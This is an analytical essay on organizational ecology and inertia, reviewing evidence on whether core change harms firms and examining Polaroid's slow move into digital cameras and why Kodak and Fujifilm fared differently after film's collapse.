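How well an organization is doing affects whether and how it changes. A firm may take over the building next door because it is doing well, or dismiss its chief executive because it is close to bankruptcy. Each column below uses an invented population of 100 strong firms with a death rate of 4 per cent and 100 weak firms with a death rate of 20 per cent.

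| | Expanding | Replacing the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which firms do it | 40 strong, 10 weak | 10 strong, 40 weak |
| True effect on each firm's death rate | Adds 4 percentage points | None |
| Death rate of firms that changed | 11.2% | 16.8% |
| Death rate of the other firms | 13.6% | 10.4% |

Suppose strong firms tend to expand and weak firms tend to replace their chief executives. Expansion could then appear to protect firms even if it harmed every firm that tried it, and replacing the chief executive could appear to make failure more likely even if it had no effect. Controlling for size and age would help only to the extent that they distinguish strong firms from weak ones.

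Beck and colleagues showed how much this can matter with data on new businesses founded in and around Munich in 1985 and 1986. They analysed the yearly employment growth of about 1,370 firms in two ways. The conventional method compares firms that have changed with firms that have not. The alternative, a fixed-effects model, compares each firm's growth before and after a change.

| Change | Effect on yearly growth, conventional method | Effect, same firm before and after |
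| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger premises | +10 points | −2 points |
| More equity | +8 points | −1 point |
| New legal form | +6 points | 0 |
| New location | +5 points | −2 points |
| New chief executive | 0 | −11 points |

Beck and colleagues consider the first four changes peripheral and replacing the chief executive a core change. The peripheral changes seemed to speed up growth only because growing firms were more likely to make them, and none of their effects in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Replacing the chief executive was followed by much slower growth. Hannan and Freeman's theory predicts this pattern, but the conventional method did not show it.

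The result for chief executives is less secure than it looks, because a fixed baseline removes differences between firms that last throughout the study but not a decline that begins halfway through. If a firm loses its main customer in 1988 and replaces its chief executive in 1989, the estimated effect of the new leader will include some of the slower growth caused by losing the customer. The firms also averaged only about two workers in their first year. Replacing the head of a two-person business replaces half the staff, which may be why the result differs from the one in Toronto.

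The method can't test Theorem 4 directly either, because an organization dies only once and has no earlier deaths to serve as a baseline. Conventional estimates for the Munich firms linked all five changes, including a new chief executive, with a lower death rate. Beck and colleagues think those estimates are probably biased, but they had no equally good way to correct them.

Henrich Greve took another approach in 1999. He first estimated how likely each organization was to change and then included that probability when he estimated the effect of changing. He was also concerned with regression towards the mean. An organization that changes after an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year anyway, so researchers can wrongly attribute the recovery to the change. Dobrev and colleagues list his study among those that found at least temporary harm to performance. The approach works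 only when researchers know enough about each organization to predict whether it will change, and registers seldom contain that much information.

### One change, several classifications

Researchers also disagree about which changes count as core. Singh, House and Tucker treated a new chief executive as a peripheral change, while Beck and colleagues treated it as a core one. Dobrev, in earlier research on newspapers, had counted a new editor-in-chief as a core change. If researchers pooled these studies, the same effect of a new leader would count for or against the theory depending on whether the change was classified as core or peripheral.

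Even the Toronto results depend on how changes are classified. Kelly and Amburgey describe a change of structure in that study as a core change, so two of the four core changes were harmful. In *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, Singh and Lumsden (1990) classify structure as peripheral when reviewing later research on Toronto voluntary organizations. Under that classification, two of the three core changes were harmful and neither peripheral change was, which fits Hannan and Freeman's theory much better.

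About half of the yearly records in the study of car makers show a shift in the midpoint of a firm's engine range. Such frequent change is hard to reconcile with the idea that organizations rarely alter their core, although early car makers may have been unusually unstable. Some of the shifts may also have been routine engine improvements, which would make the average effect of a shift on the risk of failure smaller than the effect of entering a new market.

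The records also omit abandoned attempts. In 1938 Ford tried to reach new customers with a car 600 pounds lighter than its regular model. After several years of development, engineers found that the car would cost only $36 less to build, and the company dropped it. Because Ford never sold the car, the attempt would not appear in the company's engine range. If failed attempts are more dangerous than successful ones, studies of completed changes will understate the danger of trying to change.

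### Does one change lead to another?

Kelly and Amburgey found that airlines were much more likely to make a change of strategy if they had already made one of the same type, which Hannan and Freeman had not predicted. They called this momentum, and suggested that an organization is inert when it keeps extending its past direction after its environment has changed. By that definition, an airline that keeps buying hotels because it has bought hotels before is inert, even though it changes every year. The Finnish newspapers and the American car makers showed similar patterns, though the newspapers' tendency to repeat a change faded with time. Car makers were less likely to change when the market leaders did not, but this effect was weaker in firms that had changed often before.

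The coding may account for some of the repeated changes among airlines. Airlines reported their products monthly, so one that carried mail only in some months could have been recorded as switching repeatedly between one product and several, even if its managers followed the same plan throughout.

Lasting differences between organizations can also look like momentum. Suppose that half of all firms have a 2 per cent chance of changing each year and the other half have a 20 per cent chance, and that no firm is affected by its own past. After ten years, firms that have changed at least once have a 17 per cent chance of changing in the following year, while firms that have never changed have a 4 per cent chance. This fourfold difference arises because most of the firms that have changed belong to the 20 per cent group, not because changing once made them more likely to change again.

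Beck and colleagues studied the personnel rules of a German bank, the quality rules of an international manufacturer, and Viennese newspapers' changes of printer and of publication frequency between 1918 and 1938. When they gave each rule or newspaper its own baseline chance of change, the effect reversed, and in all four data sets more past changes went with a lower chance of another. They concluded that each revision improves a rule or an organization and so reduces the need for the next one.

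That conclusion goes too far, because the fixed-effects correction is also biased. A newspaper that changed its printer exactly once had no earlier changes when it did so and made none afterwards. Because the method compares each newspaper only with itself, this history will always seem to show that one change prevents another, even if the date was random. Newspapers with two or three changes show the same bias to a lesser degree, and the Viennese newspapers that changed printer at all did so only twice on average. The conventional method therefore exaggerates momentum, while the fixed-effects method exaggerates how much one change prevents another, so the true effect is unknown.

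Findings about how age affects change depend on similar choices. In the Toronto data, older organizations at first appeared to change all their features more often than young ones. According to Singh and Lumsden, once the researchers allowed for the time since the last change, older organizations changed core features less often and peripheral features more often, as Theorem 2 would suggest. Older American health maintenance organizations also took longer than younger ones to convert from nonprofit to for-profit status. But when Beck and colleagues used fixed-effects models, they found that rules and newspapers became more likely to change as they aged.

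### Conditions and duration

The best evidence that change does harm comes from the studies of Finnish newspapers and car makers, which followed large populations over very long periods and examined when the danger occurred or what position an organization moved into. Change did no detectable harm, or did good, among the airlines and savings associations, which went through an upheaval in the middle of the study. Measurement might explain the difference, since 62 failures are too few to reveal a moderate or temporary danger. Change may also really be less dangerous when an industry's old rules have collapsed, because staying put has become dangerous too. Haveman's results favour the second explanation, but one industry in one state can't establish it.

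The kind of change seems to matter as much as whether an organization changes at all. In Toronto, the harmful changes were a new service area and a new sponsor, both of which replace the people an organization depends on. A voluntary group that loses its sponsor before a new one trusts it may run out of money, even if its staff work as before. The peripheral changes in Munich did not harm growth.

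The newspapers' risk of failure was highest immediately after a change and then declined. Dobrev and colleagues summarize the wider research as finding that the harm lasts as long as the transformation does. These findings don't give a standard recovery time, but they suggest that a newspaper would recover sooner from a change of printer than from a change of sponsor.

The same relative increase in risk also causes more extra deaths among organizations whose death rate is already high. If a change triples the death rate for a year, a population that normally loses 1 per cent of its members will lose 3 per cent, which is two extra deaths per hundred. A population that normally loses 10 per cent, as young and small organizations often do, will lose 30 per cent, which is twenty extra.

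## Inability or belief: Polaroid and digital imaging

Records of changes and closures do not show why a company held back from a change it had the means to make. An established firm may miss a new technology because its people cannot make and sell the new product, or because its leaders think the product is not worth selling. Hiring engineers can solve the first problem, but it achieves little if the leaders refuse to sell what the engineers design.

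The best-known case for the second explanation is Polaroid, the American company that introduced the first instant camera in 1948. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied its response to digital imaging in depth in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*. Earlier work on inertia had emphasized that firms mostly learn things close to what they already know. Tripsas and Gavetti added that managers' understanding of their business directs where a firm searches, and so influences which skills it builds. Polaroid's managers had firm beliefs about where profit comes from. Danneels later made a related argument about Smith Corona, whose managers misjudged what their brand could sell.

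### An early start and a late launch

Polaroid had been anticipating digital photography for two decades when it went bankrupt in 2001, although *The Polaroid Promise* recalls that news reports blamed the bankruptcy on its failure to do so. Buse, in *How Polaroid's deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall*, describes patent applications from 1980 for an electronic camera with a preview screen on the back. Polaroid set up a research unit for electronic imaging in 1981. In 1984, a 63-page report commissioned by the company concluded that amateur photography was moving towards electronic processing and viewing on television, with paper copies optional.

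Digital imaging also took more than 40 per cent of Polaroid's research and development spending by 1989 and 66 per cent by 1996, according to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides that draws on Tripsas and Gavetti's paper.

Gavetti retold the story of the camera in Tuck School of Business' *The Business Case For An Open Mind*. In the mid-1980s, the digital imaging group tried to build a digital version of the classic Polaroid camera, one that would print its own pictures. Neither the sensors nor the printers were good enough, so the group turned to a camera without a printer. By 1993 it had a working prototype of a consumer camera with about a million pixels, which Gavetti calls arguably the first of its kind. Senior managers opposed the project, and the group had to work instead on a digital X-ray machine, which flopped.

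Polaroid launched a digital camera, the PDC-2000, in March 1996, when more than forty other firms were already selling them. It was a good product, with a sensor that Polaroid had designed itself, and a European press association named it the best digital product of the year, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000*.

The PDC-2000 was not meant for families, though. Davies gives its price as roughly $3,000 to $5,000, and the launch announcement, reposted in Wanafoto's *Polaroid PDC-2000 digital camera* (1996), described it as being for professionals in business and government. If Polaroid could not make the camera cheaply in 1996, it probably could not have done so in 1993. An earlier launch might have given the company experience and a reputation among professionals, but not a mass market.

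### Money in film

Polaroid sold its cameras at or below cost and made its profit on film. Managers called this the razor-and-blades model, after companies that sell a cheap razor to sell blades. In a passage Davies quotes from the paper, one executive said that in photography "all the money is in the software", by which he meant film. Polaroid had good reason to believe this. From the late 1940s to the late 1970s, its sales grew by 23 per cent a year and its profits by 17 per cent.

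An invented example shows why a digital camera looked unattractive. Suppose an instant camera costs $50 to make and sells for $40, and its owner then buys 30 packs of film that cost $4 each to make and sell for $12. The company loses $10 on the camera and earns $240 on the film, for a total profit of $230. A digital camera that costs $400 to make and sells for $600 brings a one-time profit of $200. The profit margin is 67 per cent on film and 33 per cent on the digital camera, so a manager who ranks products by margin will keep investing in film.

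That comparison is misleading if the customer is about to buy a digital camera from another company, because the film profit will disappear anyway. Let p be the chance that this happens, and assume that people who buy a digital camera stop buying film. Staying with film earns $230 × (1 − p) on average, so selling the digital camera is better when p is above 13 per cent. But if competition reduces the profit on a digital camera to $30, p has to be above 87 per cent. Managers who expected low margins on digital cameras could therefore have held back after a sensible calculation. To attribute the delay to a fixed belief, a researcher has to show that managers did not make this calculation, or that they ignored its result as the chance of losing customers rose.

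### Why the research continued

Polaroid's managers spent a lot on digital research, which is odd if they thought that only film made money. Tripsas and Gavetti point to a second belief, that new technology creates its own markets. Edwin Land, the company's founder, wanted his inventors to make things people did not know they wanted until they could buy them.

The clearest example was the SX-70 instant camera of 1972. According to Davies, its development took eight and a half years and $500 million. Time's *Polaroid's Big Gamble on Small Cameras* reports that Polaroid spent nothing on market research beforehand. The cost of the factories nearly crippled the company, but the camera earned good profits once cheaper models appeared. Polaroid launched an instant movie system on the same principle in 1977, but it lost to video. The company wrote off $68 million, yet its leaders continued to believe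 in long research projects.

At Polaroid, then, a research project did not need a forecast of who would buy the result. Questions about profit came up only when a product was nearly ready for sale, and by then the first belief counted against a camera that used no film. Engineers could keep seeking better ways to capture an image while hardly anyone looked for a way to earn money from it. This is a better explanation for Polaroid's large research budget and few successful products than the idea that managers simply ignored digital photography.

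Polaroid's digital imaging group thought that cameras were the future, while senior managers thought that the company should stay with consumables. Both sides could draw on the same laboratories and engineers, so the company's skills cannot explain why they disagreed. Gavetti (2005), in *Cognition and Hierarchy*, argued that research on capabilities had largely neglected both managers' thinking and their rank. At Polaroid, rank decided which belief the company acted on. The two sides also had different interests, however, because the group's jobs depended on digital products and senior managers had to answer for the profits from film.

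### Which products should the belief have favoured?

If the belief in consumables guided Polaroid's choices, its record should show that it pursued digital products that use up paper or film and neglected those that do not.

| Product | Uses up paper, film or ink? | What Polaroid did | Fits the prediction? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital camera with a built-in printer, mid-1980s | Yes | Worked on it until the technology proved inadequate | Yes |
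| Scanners, late 1980s | No | Sold a full range | No |
| Megapixel camera, prototype by 1993 | No | Held it back until 1996 | Yes |
| Helios, a medical imaging system | Yes | Invested heavily | Yes |
| Home printers, 1990s | Yes | Stayed out | No |
| Cheap digital cameras, by 2001 | No | Sold them in large numbers | No |
| New printing technologies, 2001 | Yes | Built its strategy around them | Yes |

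According to the blog Enterprise Garage, Helios (probably the X-ray machine in Gavetti's account) received up to four times as much money as the consumer camera. This difference in funding fits the belief well.

The belief in consumables cannot be the whole explanation for what Polaroid missed, and home printers are the most serious exception. As with instant cameras, a company can sell printers cheaply and profit from the supplies, so managers who believed in consumables should have been eager to make them. Yet Polaroid stayed out of the market while it boomed (Taipei Times, 2001). Perhaps the company lacked the skills for inkjet printing, or did not want to sell a product so similar to everyone else's.

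The last row of the table shows how long the belief lasted. In 1993 Polaroid's chairman, Mac Booth, announced that the company would never again spend so much time and money on a single photographic project. Gary DiCamillo later succeeded him, and supporters of the episodic view would expect a new leader to make core change easier. DiCamillo did change a good deal, with plans to run the film business for profit instead of growth, outsource much of the manufacturing and license Polaroid's inventions to other firms. But in 2001 he still said that there was "very little profit in selling cameras" and that the potential profit in digital imaging lay in consumables and infrastructure, according to InternetNews' *Opal, Onyx Spell Future for Polaroid*.

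DiCamillo cited surveys showing that only 2 per cent of the images people had printed the year before were digital, although manufacturers had sold more than 11 million digital cameras that year. He concluded that printing was too difficult and expensive, and that people would print many more digital images if it were easier. The figures fit equally well with digital camera owners being content to view their pictures on a screen, as Polaroid's own report had suggested in 1984. His remark is better evidence of belief than an executive's later recollection, because he made it while the company was still choosing its strategy.

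### Did Polaroid lack the skills?

The 1993 prototype and the PDC-2000 are strong evidence against the simplest version of the capability view, that Polaroid could not make a digital camera. A prototype the company showed its stockholders in 1988 used a sensor from Texas Instruments, according to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid 8801 (1988)*. By 1996 Polaroid was designing its own sensors.

Polaroid did less well at turning technology into a line of affordable products. In 1998 it announced a cheaper camera based on Intel's electronics, which another firm would assemble. According to Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid Portable PC Camera (1998)*, it dropped the project and put its name on cameras from outside suppliers. Outsourcing alone does not prove weakness, because contractors had assembled Polaroid's cameras before the SX-70. Polaroid could also sell cheap digital cameras once it had them.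 By 2001 it ranked second to Sony in overall digital camera sales and led in food stores, drugstores and mass-market chains, which had been of little use for selling a $3,000 camera.

The belief may have caused some of the skill shortage. The blog Enterprise Garage reports that Polaroid hired about 300 digital imaging engineers from outside in the 1990s and that nearly all of them had left within five years. Engineers whose products never go on sale have an obvious reason to leave. A researcher comparing Polaroid's staff with Sony's in 1998 would then have found a shortage of skill and might have missed the earlier decisions that caused it. Tripsas and Gavetti had this sequence in mind when they connected managers' beliefs to the skills a company accumulates, although a blog's summary is thin evidence that it happened at Polaroid.

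Buse also attributes the delay to Polaroid's laboratories, which were never satisfied with the resolution of their digital prototypes. Image quality was a sensitive subject because the company was proud of its film's sharpness, while many photographers thought less of it. In Leonard's terms this would be a core rigidity, a standard of good work that had served film well but held back its replacement. That standard could have delayed the digital camera even if every manager had expected the camera to make money.

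### Identity, the market and debt

Polaroid also saw itself as a company led by science. Air & Space's *Why Polaroid Inspired Both Steve Jobs and Andy Warhol* quotes Land as saying that marketing is what you do if your product is no good. This identity helps explain why the company did so little commercial research and perhaps why it avoided home printers. It does not explain the opposition to the 1993 camera, which was an original invention from Polaroid's own laboratory. If Polaroid saw itself as an instant photography company, it should have welcomed the digital camera even more. EPI-centre, reporting on the PDC-2000, found it surprising that a company so experienced in making pictures without a processing delay had taken so long. An identity based on instant *prints* would explain the opposition, but it would be hard to distinguish from the belief that prints were the source of profit.

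A stronger objection is that the managers may have been right about cameras. By 2001 Polaroid was selling many digital cameras but earning little from them in a fiercely competitive, low-margin market. Mobile phones later took over most of the market for cheap cameras. The managers could have been wrong that people would keep buying prints but right that cameras were a poor business. In that case, launching the prototype in 1993 would have brought Polaroid into the market earlier without giving it a lasting replacement for film.

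The bankruptcy had other causes as well. Polaroid had borrowed heavily in 1988 to fight off a takeover by the investor group Shamrock Holdings, and it owed more than $900 million when it filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2001, according to CNNMoney's *Polaroid files Chapter 11* (2001). Davies puts the losses on digital imaging at $120 million to $130 million, about a seventh of that debt. The bankruptcy petition listed assets of $1.8 billion against liabilities of $948.4 million, and an analyst quoted by CFO thought the company should never have died. With less debt, Polaroid might have survived the same mistakes for longer. One-hour photo shops had also made instant film less attractive, independently of digital cameras.

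However, a shortage of money does not explain the original delay well. In 1991, just before the prototype was ready, Kodak paid Polaroid $925 million in damages for infringing its instant-photography patents.

### What one company can show

Tripsas and Gavetti published their study a year before Polaroid's bankruptcy, so they did not build their explanation around it. They set out to explain how the company responded to digital imaging, and the evidence for that is fairly good. Gavetti later made a much larger claim, that Polaroid failed because its managers would not adapt their beliefs. That is true only if different beliefs would have saved the company despite its debt and the low profits on cameras.

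Polaroid shows that an established firm can build a new technology early and still be late to sell it, so technical skill is not enough. But one case cannot show how often managers' beliefs are the obstacle. Other companies may have believed just as firmly in making money from consumables and prospered, and nobody would have studied them as examples of inertia.

Comparing several companies would help test the belief explanation. Cohen and Tripsas (2018) followed photography firms through the change from analogue to digital technology to find out why some established firms were better than others at inventing in the new field. Invention was not Polaroid's main difficulty, so the test would also need to examine product launches. A researcher could collect annual reports and speeches from the 1980s, record where each firm's leaders said their profits came from, and identify the firms that had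 similar prototypes by the early 1990s. If beliefs mattered, then among these firms, those whose leaders expected their profits to come from film should have taken longer to start selling a digital camera.

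## Kodak and Fujifilm after the collapse of film

Kodak, unlike Polaroid, had a close counterpart that survived, its smaller Japanese rival Fujifilm. The two companies made colour film by similar methods, and demand for it collapsed after 2000 as people switched to digital cameras. Kodak, the American company that had turned photography into a mass pastime, filed for bankruptcy in January 2012. Fujifilm reported a record profit in 2015.

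Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022) traced half a century of Kodak's decisions through its records and interviews with 27 people who helped make them, in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*. They published a later version as *The Problem of Sustaining a Successful Enterprise* (2025). Most of the older Kodak figures below come from these two works. The 2026 results come from PetaPixel's *Kodak's Transformed Business Has Improved for Four Straight Quarters* (2026) and Pageau's *Kodak reports 3% revenue growth in third quarter as printing declines* (2026). Most of the Fujifilm figures come from Photoxels' *Fujifilm*, which reproduces a company press release and part of a memoir by Shigetaka Komori, who became Fujifilm's president in 2000.

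| | Kodak | Fujifilm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | More than 145,000 (1980s) | 81,000 at its peak, about 70,000 when film collapsed |
| Place of film in the business | The only large source of cash, although copiers and drugs brought in over 40% of sales (1991–93) | 60% of sales and two-thirds of profit, including other photographic materials (2000) |
| The fall in film | Sales began to decline in 2001 | Photographic materials were losing money by about 2005 |
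| Later revenue | $311 million in the second quarter of 2026, $276 million in the third | $20.8 billion in the year to March 2015 |
| Later businesses | Commercial printing, materials and chemicals, film (2026) | Health care, industrial materials, office documents, digital imaging, optical devices, graphic systems (2015) |

Fujifilm's revenue averaged $5.2 billion a quarter in 2015, about 17 times Kodak's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But Kodak is still in business, so a study that counted only closures would classify it as a survivor.

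### Kodak's early start

Steve Sasson, a Kodak engineer, built the first portable digital camera in 1975, but managers declined to sell it. They doubted that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television screen, and they thought the camera was too expensive and its pictures too coarse. In the popular version of these events, Kodak invented the digital camera and then ignored it.

Kodak nevertheless kept working on the technology. It had assigned 22 researchers to develop electronic sensors in 1972, and in 1986 it built the first sensor with more than a million pixels. In 1978 its forecasters correctly predicted that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, and digital cameras first outsold film cameras in 2002. Between 1966 and 2006 Kodak spent $28.7 billion on research and development of all kinds, a share of sales similar to Fujifilm's.

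For most of that time, hardly anyone wanted to buy the results. In the 1980s, four out of five film cameras in use had cost less than $50, and they took pictures as sharp as a two-megapixel digital camera's. Kodak's 1991 professional digital camera cost at least $20,000, and the company sold 974 of them in about three years. In 1992 the stock analyst Ty Govatos described Kodak's work on electronic photography as a ten-year "panic" that was costing $200 million to $400 million a year. If his figures were right and the cost had been steady, Kodak had lost $2 billion to $4 billion before a mass market existed. It lost another $440 million on digital products in 1997.

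Kodak was ready when customers finally began buying digital cameras, and it led digital camera sales in the United States in 2004 and 2005. But its digital photography business had not broken even until 2003, and mobile phones with good cameras were about to take most of the market.

Vinokurova and Kapoor conclude that evidence of inertia at Kodak is limited. Their interviewees had worked there for 24 years on average and had reason to remember the company as energetic, but its products, patents and spending are on record. Kodak's history also includes some fairly clear examples of inertia. In 1975 it introduced an excellent office copier but never built the national sales and service organization it needed to challenge Xerox, partly because it was used to selling through dealers, whereas copier companies leased machines directly to offices and charged by the copy. Until the late 1990s, Kodak's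 leaders also judged digital projects against the profits from film, which almost no other business could match.

Kodak tried to change a great deal, so it is better evidence of why such attempts fail than of why organizations never make them. It noticed the change early and put money into it, which covers the sensing and most of the seizing in Teece's account of dynamic capability, but it never rebuilt itself around a business that could replace film.

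### A skill that anyone could buy

Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argued in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that the main difficulty was the technology. To make colour film, a factory had to coat a 60-inch-wide plastic sheet with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, each of a precise thickness, while the sheet moved at 300 feet a minute. Workers then cut and packed the film, and the whole process took place in the dark. Only Fujifilm and the European firm Agfa-Gevaert could do this well enough and on a large enough scale to seriously challenge Kodak.

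Digital cameras used semiconductors, a technology unrelated to coating film. Suppliers sold the parts on the open market, and a good engineer could assemble a camera from them. Kodak could make sensors, and its researchers invented the colour filter now used in virtually every colour sensor, but it had little hope of competing with high-volume producers.

Tushman and Anderson would call such a change competence-destroying, because film skills were no use in making digital cameras. But Kodak had also acquired the new skills. Its problem was that they earned little, because hundreds of other companies could buy what Kodak had learned to make. This differs from a core rigidity, in which old strengths get in the way of new work. Shih points out that Sony and Panasonic, electronics companies with no film business to protect, also lost their advantage when televisions could be assembled from standard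 parts.

Shih has a stake in this explanation because it excuses the division he ran. In a comment on Shih's article, a reader who had worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital imaging, pointed to the years before Shih arrived. At least the claim that barriers to entry were low has independent support. Vinokurova and Kapoor note that newcomers could license the main components and hire contract manufacturers to build up-to-date cameras.

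Kodak had also followed the usual advice to organize new work separately. From the mid-1990s it kept digital products in their own division, free of the film business's equipment and habits. The division won its leading market share, but some managers from the film side felt entitled to jobs in it or wanted to control how its products reached the shops. In 2003 Kodak merged the division with the consumer film and professional businesses. The separate division had built good cameras, but it could not make them profitable or find work for thousands of people with film skills.

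### Shrinking a film factory

Both companies also had to run a film business in decline. Suppose a factory costs $600 million a year to keep open, however much film it makes, and each roll costs another $1 to produce and sells for $4.

| Rolls sold in a year | 300 million | 200 million | 150 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly profit | $300 million | 0 | −$150 million |

Losing a third of its sales wipes out the factory's profit, and losing half produces a large loss. At 150 million rolls, the factory could break even by raising the price to $5, but only if no customer responded by buying a digital camera.

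Making film in smaller batches was only a limited remedy for falling sales. Shih recalls that one type of Kodak film sold less in a year than a single production run made. Film has a limited shelf life, so the company could not make several years' supply at once. Setup would have taken up a larger share of a shorter run's time and materials. Dropping the product would have pushed the remaining photographers towards digital cameras and left fewer rolls to spread the factory's fixed costs over. Cinema film covered much of those costs until theatres switched to digital projection.

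Komori writes that Fujifilm's factories and sales offices would likewise have become a huge fixed cost, and that the company might not have survived if it had waited another year or two and met the 2008 financial crisis unprepared.

### Kodak's chemical and drug businesses

Kodak had tried something similar before Fujifilm began to rebuild itself around chemistry. Its film researchers had built a library of 500,000 compounds, and managers hoped that some would make good medicines. In 1988 Kodak bought the pharmaceutical company Sterling Drug for $5.1 billion so it could test drugs and bring them to market. By 1991 Kodak's health division brought in about a quarter of both the company's revenue and its earnings. Kodak also owned Eastman Chemical, which George Eastman had founded in 1920 to supply his film factories.

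Kodak had borrowed to buy Sterling, raising its debt from 35 per cent of its capital to more than half. By 1993 it owed $9.5 billion. Some of Sterling's most promising drugs disappointed in trials, and mergers created rivals with far larger research budgets. The board dismissed the chief executive, Kay Whitmore, in 1993, partly because Sterling had not paid off quickly enough. His successor, George Fisher, thought the chemical, drug and photography businesses were all good, but only film produced enough cash to invest, and it could not support all three.

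Fisher decided that Kodak was in the picture business. In 1994 Kodak sold Sterling in parts to three buyers for a total of about $6.2 billion and made Eastman Chemical an independent company, which took $2 billion of debt with it. Before tax, the two steps could have covered most of Kodak's debt. They also left Kodak far more dependent on photography seven years before film sales began to fall.

Kodak then tried to profit from digital photography as it had from film, by selling a machine and earning its money on the supplies the machine used. In 2005 it appointed Antonio Perez, formerly of Hewlett-Packard, as chief executive, and in 2007 it launched a range of home printers. Ink was one of the few products with profit margins close to those of film. Apple introduced the iPhone in the same year, and people increasingly shared pictures on screens instead of printing them. The cost of building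 up the printer business and closing film factories left Kodak short of cash, and it filed for bankruptcy in 2012.

### Fujifilm leaves the centre of photography

Fujifilm sold digital cameras too, but they did not replace film. Komori cut back the photographic business and invested in other fields. Gulf News' *Fujifilm is doing well with its second shot* mentions Ebola drugs, anti-ageing lotions and stem cell research, and gives the company's record profit as 119 billion yen (about $950 million), a little under 5 per cent of its $20.8 billion in sales. The businesses that replaced film's revenue earned much less on each sale than film once had.

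Shih credits Fujifilm with applying its skills in organic chemistry and high-speed coating to other complex materials. The table shows what each new business could plausibly reuse.

| New business | What film could supply | What film could not supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Films for flat screens and touch panels | Making clear plastic sheet and coating it evenly | Orders from electronics companies |
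| Cosmetics, a division from 2006 | Chemistry of gelatin and of fading colours | A beauty brand and shops to stock it |
| Drugs | Organic chemistry | Clinical trials and official approval |
| Digital X-ray equipment and endoscopes | Knowledge of image quality | Much of the electronics and precision engineering |

The display films are the most convincing case. Film manufacturers had used acetate as a base since the middle of the twentieth century, and TAC, one of the films in a liquid crystal screen, is also an acetate. Fujifilm says it adapted its display films from technology it had perfected in photography. If a student post on a Harvard website is right, Fujifilm has 70 per cent of the world market for TAC film.

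The connection to film is looser for the other businesses. Film holds its light-sensitive chemicals in gelatin, which comes from collagen, a protein also found in skin. Fujifilm's chemists may therefore have had a start in cosmetics, but they could not have learned from film how to sell a face cream. The same post describes a series of acquisitions that supplied what Fujifilm lacked. In Fujifilm's *Innovation Interviews Spotlight*, its president, Teiichi Goto, calls the resulting collection of businesses "highly rational and technologically in sync". Companies can usually find a link like this after they have diversified, and Kodak gave much the same reason for buying Sterling. Fujifilm's total revenue also includes its office document business, so not all of it can be attributed to film chemistry.

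### Why did the two companies fare differently?

Kodak also had reusable chemical skills, so they cannot fully explain why it and Fujifilm fared differently. Eastman Chemical became a major producer of chemicals, fibres and plastics after separating from Kodak. In 2020, Kodak set up a division to make ingredients for generic drugs. In the second quarter of 2026, its materials and chemicals business, which includes cinema film, grew by $30 million to $105 million, while printing grew by $17 million to $195 million. In the third quarter, materials grew again and printing declined. If Kodak's chemical skills could support new growth more than a decade after its bankruptcy, they were probably good enough to do so in the 1990s.

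Kodak diversified before Fujifilm did, so earlier diversification does not explain Fujifilm's better outcome either. But Kodak sold most of its other businesses before demand for film collapsed. The outcomes may have depended on how much each company still owned outside film at that point. Fujifilm earned 40 per cent of its revenue from other products in 2000, so it had other businesses to expand.

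The two companies' finances explain more of the difference. Komori lists "a sound financial footing" among the advantages he inherited, whereas Fisher took over a company with heavy debts and felt he had to choose. However, Kodak had taken on much of that debt by choice, and its film business kept earning large profits after the debt had fallen. A shortage of cash therefore helps explain the sales of 1994 but not the later decision to bet on home printers.

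In his memoir, Komori favours leadership as the explanation, as successful executives tend to. The choice of direction clearly mattered, since Fisher led Kodak back towards photography and Komori led Fujifilm away from it. But the two cases fit badly with the idea, common in the episodic view, that outsiders make core change easier. Komori had joined Fujifilm straight from university in 1963. Fisher came to Kodak from Motorola and Perez from Hewlett-Packard, and both changed the company a good deal without saving it.

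Kodak's investors may have made diversification harder. Benner (2010), in *Securities Analysts and Incumbent Response to Radical Technological Change*, examined how analysts reacted when established companies responded to digital photography and internet telephone calls. She told the Star Tribune that analysts preferred incremental change to breakthroughs. According to INFORMS's *Securities Analysts’ Reports Slow Adoption of New Technology* (2010), analysts' reluctance to recommend companies that adopted the new methods may have harmed those companies. Benner's companion study, *Financial market reactions following technological discontinuities*, found that analysts' reports mostly did not mention the new technologies.

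Analysts' influence on Kodak is easier to see in the case of Sterling than in digital photography, where they did not stop Kodak from investing through decades of losses. Kodak's shares fell by about 20 per cent in the months after it bought Sterling. In 1989 the analyst Peter Enderlin thought Sterling would probably succeed in perhaps ten years, which was "longer than the market is willing to give the company". Kodak sold Sterling six years after buying it.

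Investors may have been right to be impatient. A shareholder who wants to own a drug company can buy shares in one without the 62 per cent premium Kodak paid. When Kodak spun off Eastman Chemical, its shareholders received shares in the new company, and those who kept them still owned a successful business after Kodak went bankrupt. Kodak's film workers had no such protection. Whether Kodak should have kept its other businesses therefore depends partly on whether the aim was to preserve the organization or its owners' money.

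Debt and impatience seem to have led Kodak to give up its alternatives too early, and Shih explains why digital cameras could not replace them. Fujifilm had both the money to build alternatives when it needed them and a leader willing to do so.

### What two companies cannot settle

Kodak and Fujifilm differed in their leaders, debts, investors, remaining businesses, size and nationality. With only two companies, each of these differences matches the outcome, so the comparison cannot measure how much any one of them mattered. The comparison is better at ruling out explanations based on something the companies shared, such as skill in chemistry or the share of sales they spent on research.

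Agfa-Gevaert would be a useful third case because it had belonged to Bayer, a chemical and drug company. A researcher could ask whether access to Bayer's money and knowledge of other markets made its film business easier to redirect. Comparing Fujifilm with other Japanese film manufacturers would help separate the effect of a company's leadership from that of its country's investors.

Luck is harder to account for. Flat screens were spreading just as film declined, which gave Fujifilm a growing market for its coating skills. Kodak entered the drug industry shortly before a wave of mergers left its drug business too small to compete on research. If the screen industry had settled on a material that Fujifilm could not make, or if one of Sterling's heart drugs had succeeded, business schools might now teach Kodak as the success and Fujifilm as the failure.

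## Do theories built on firms hold for donor-funded research groups?

Kodak lost its income when photographers no longer wanted film. A research group funded by grants and donations doesn't have customers like these, because its donors pay for work that other people use. Its income therefore may not depend on whether its research is good or widely read. Hannan and Freeman meant their theory to cover both kinds of organization, but this difference could make such a group either more or less inert than a firm.

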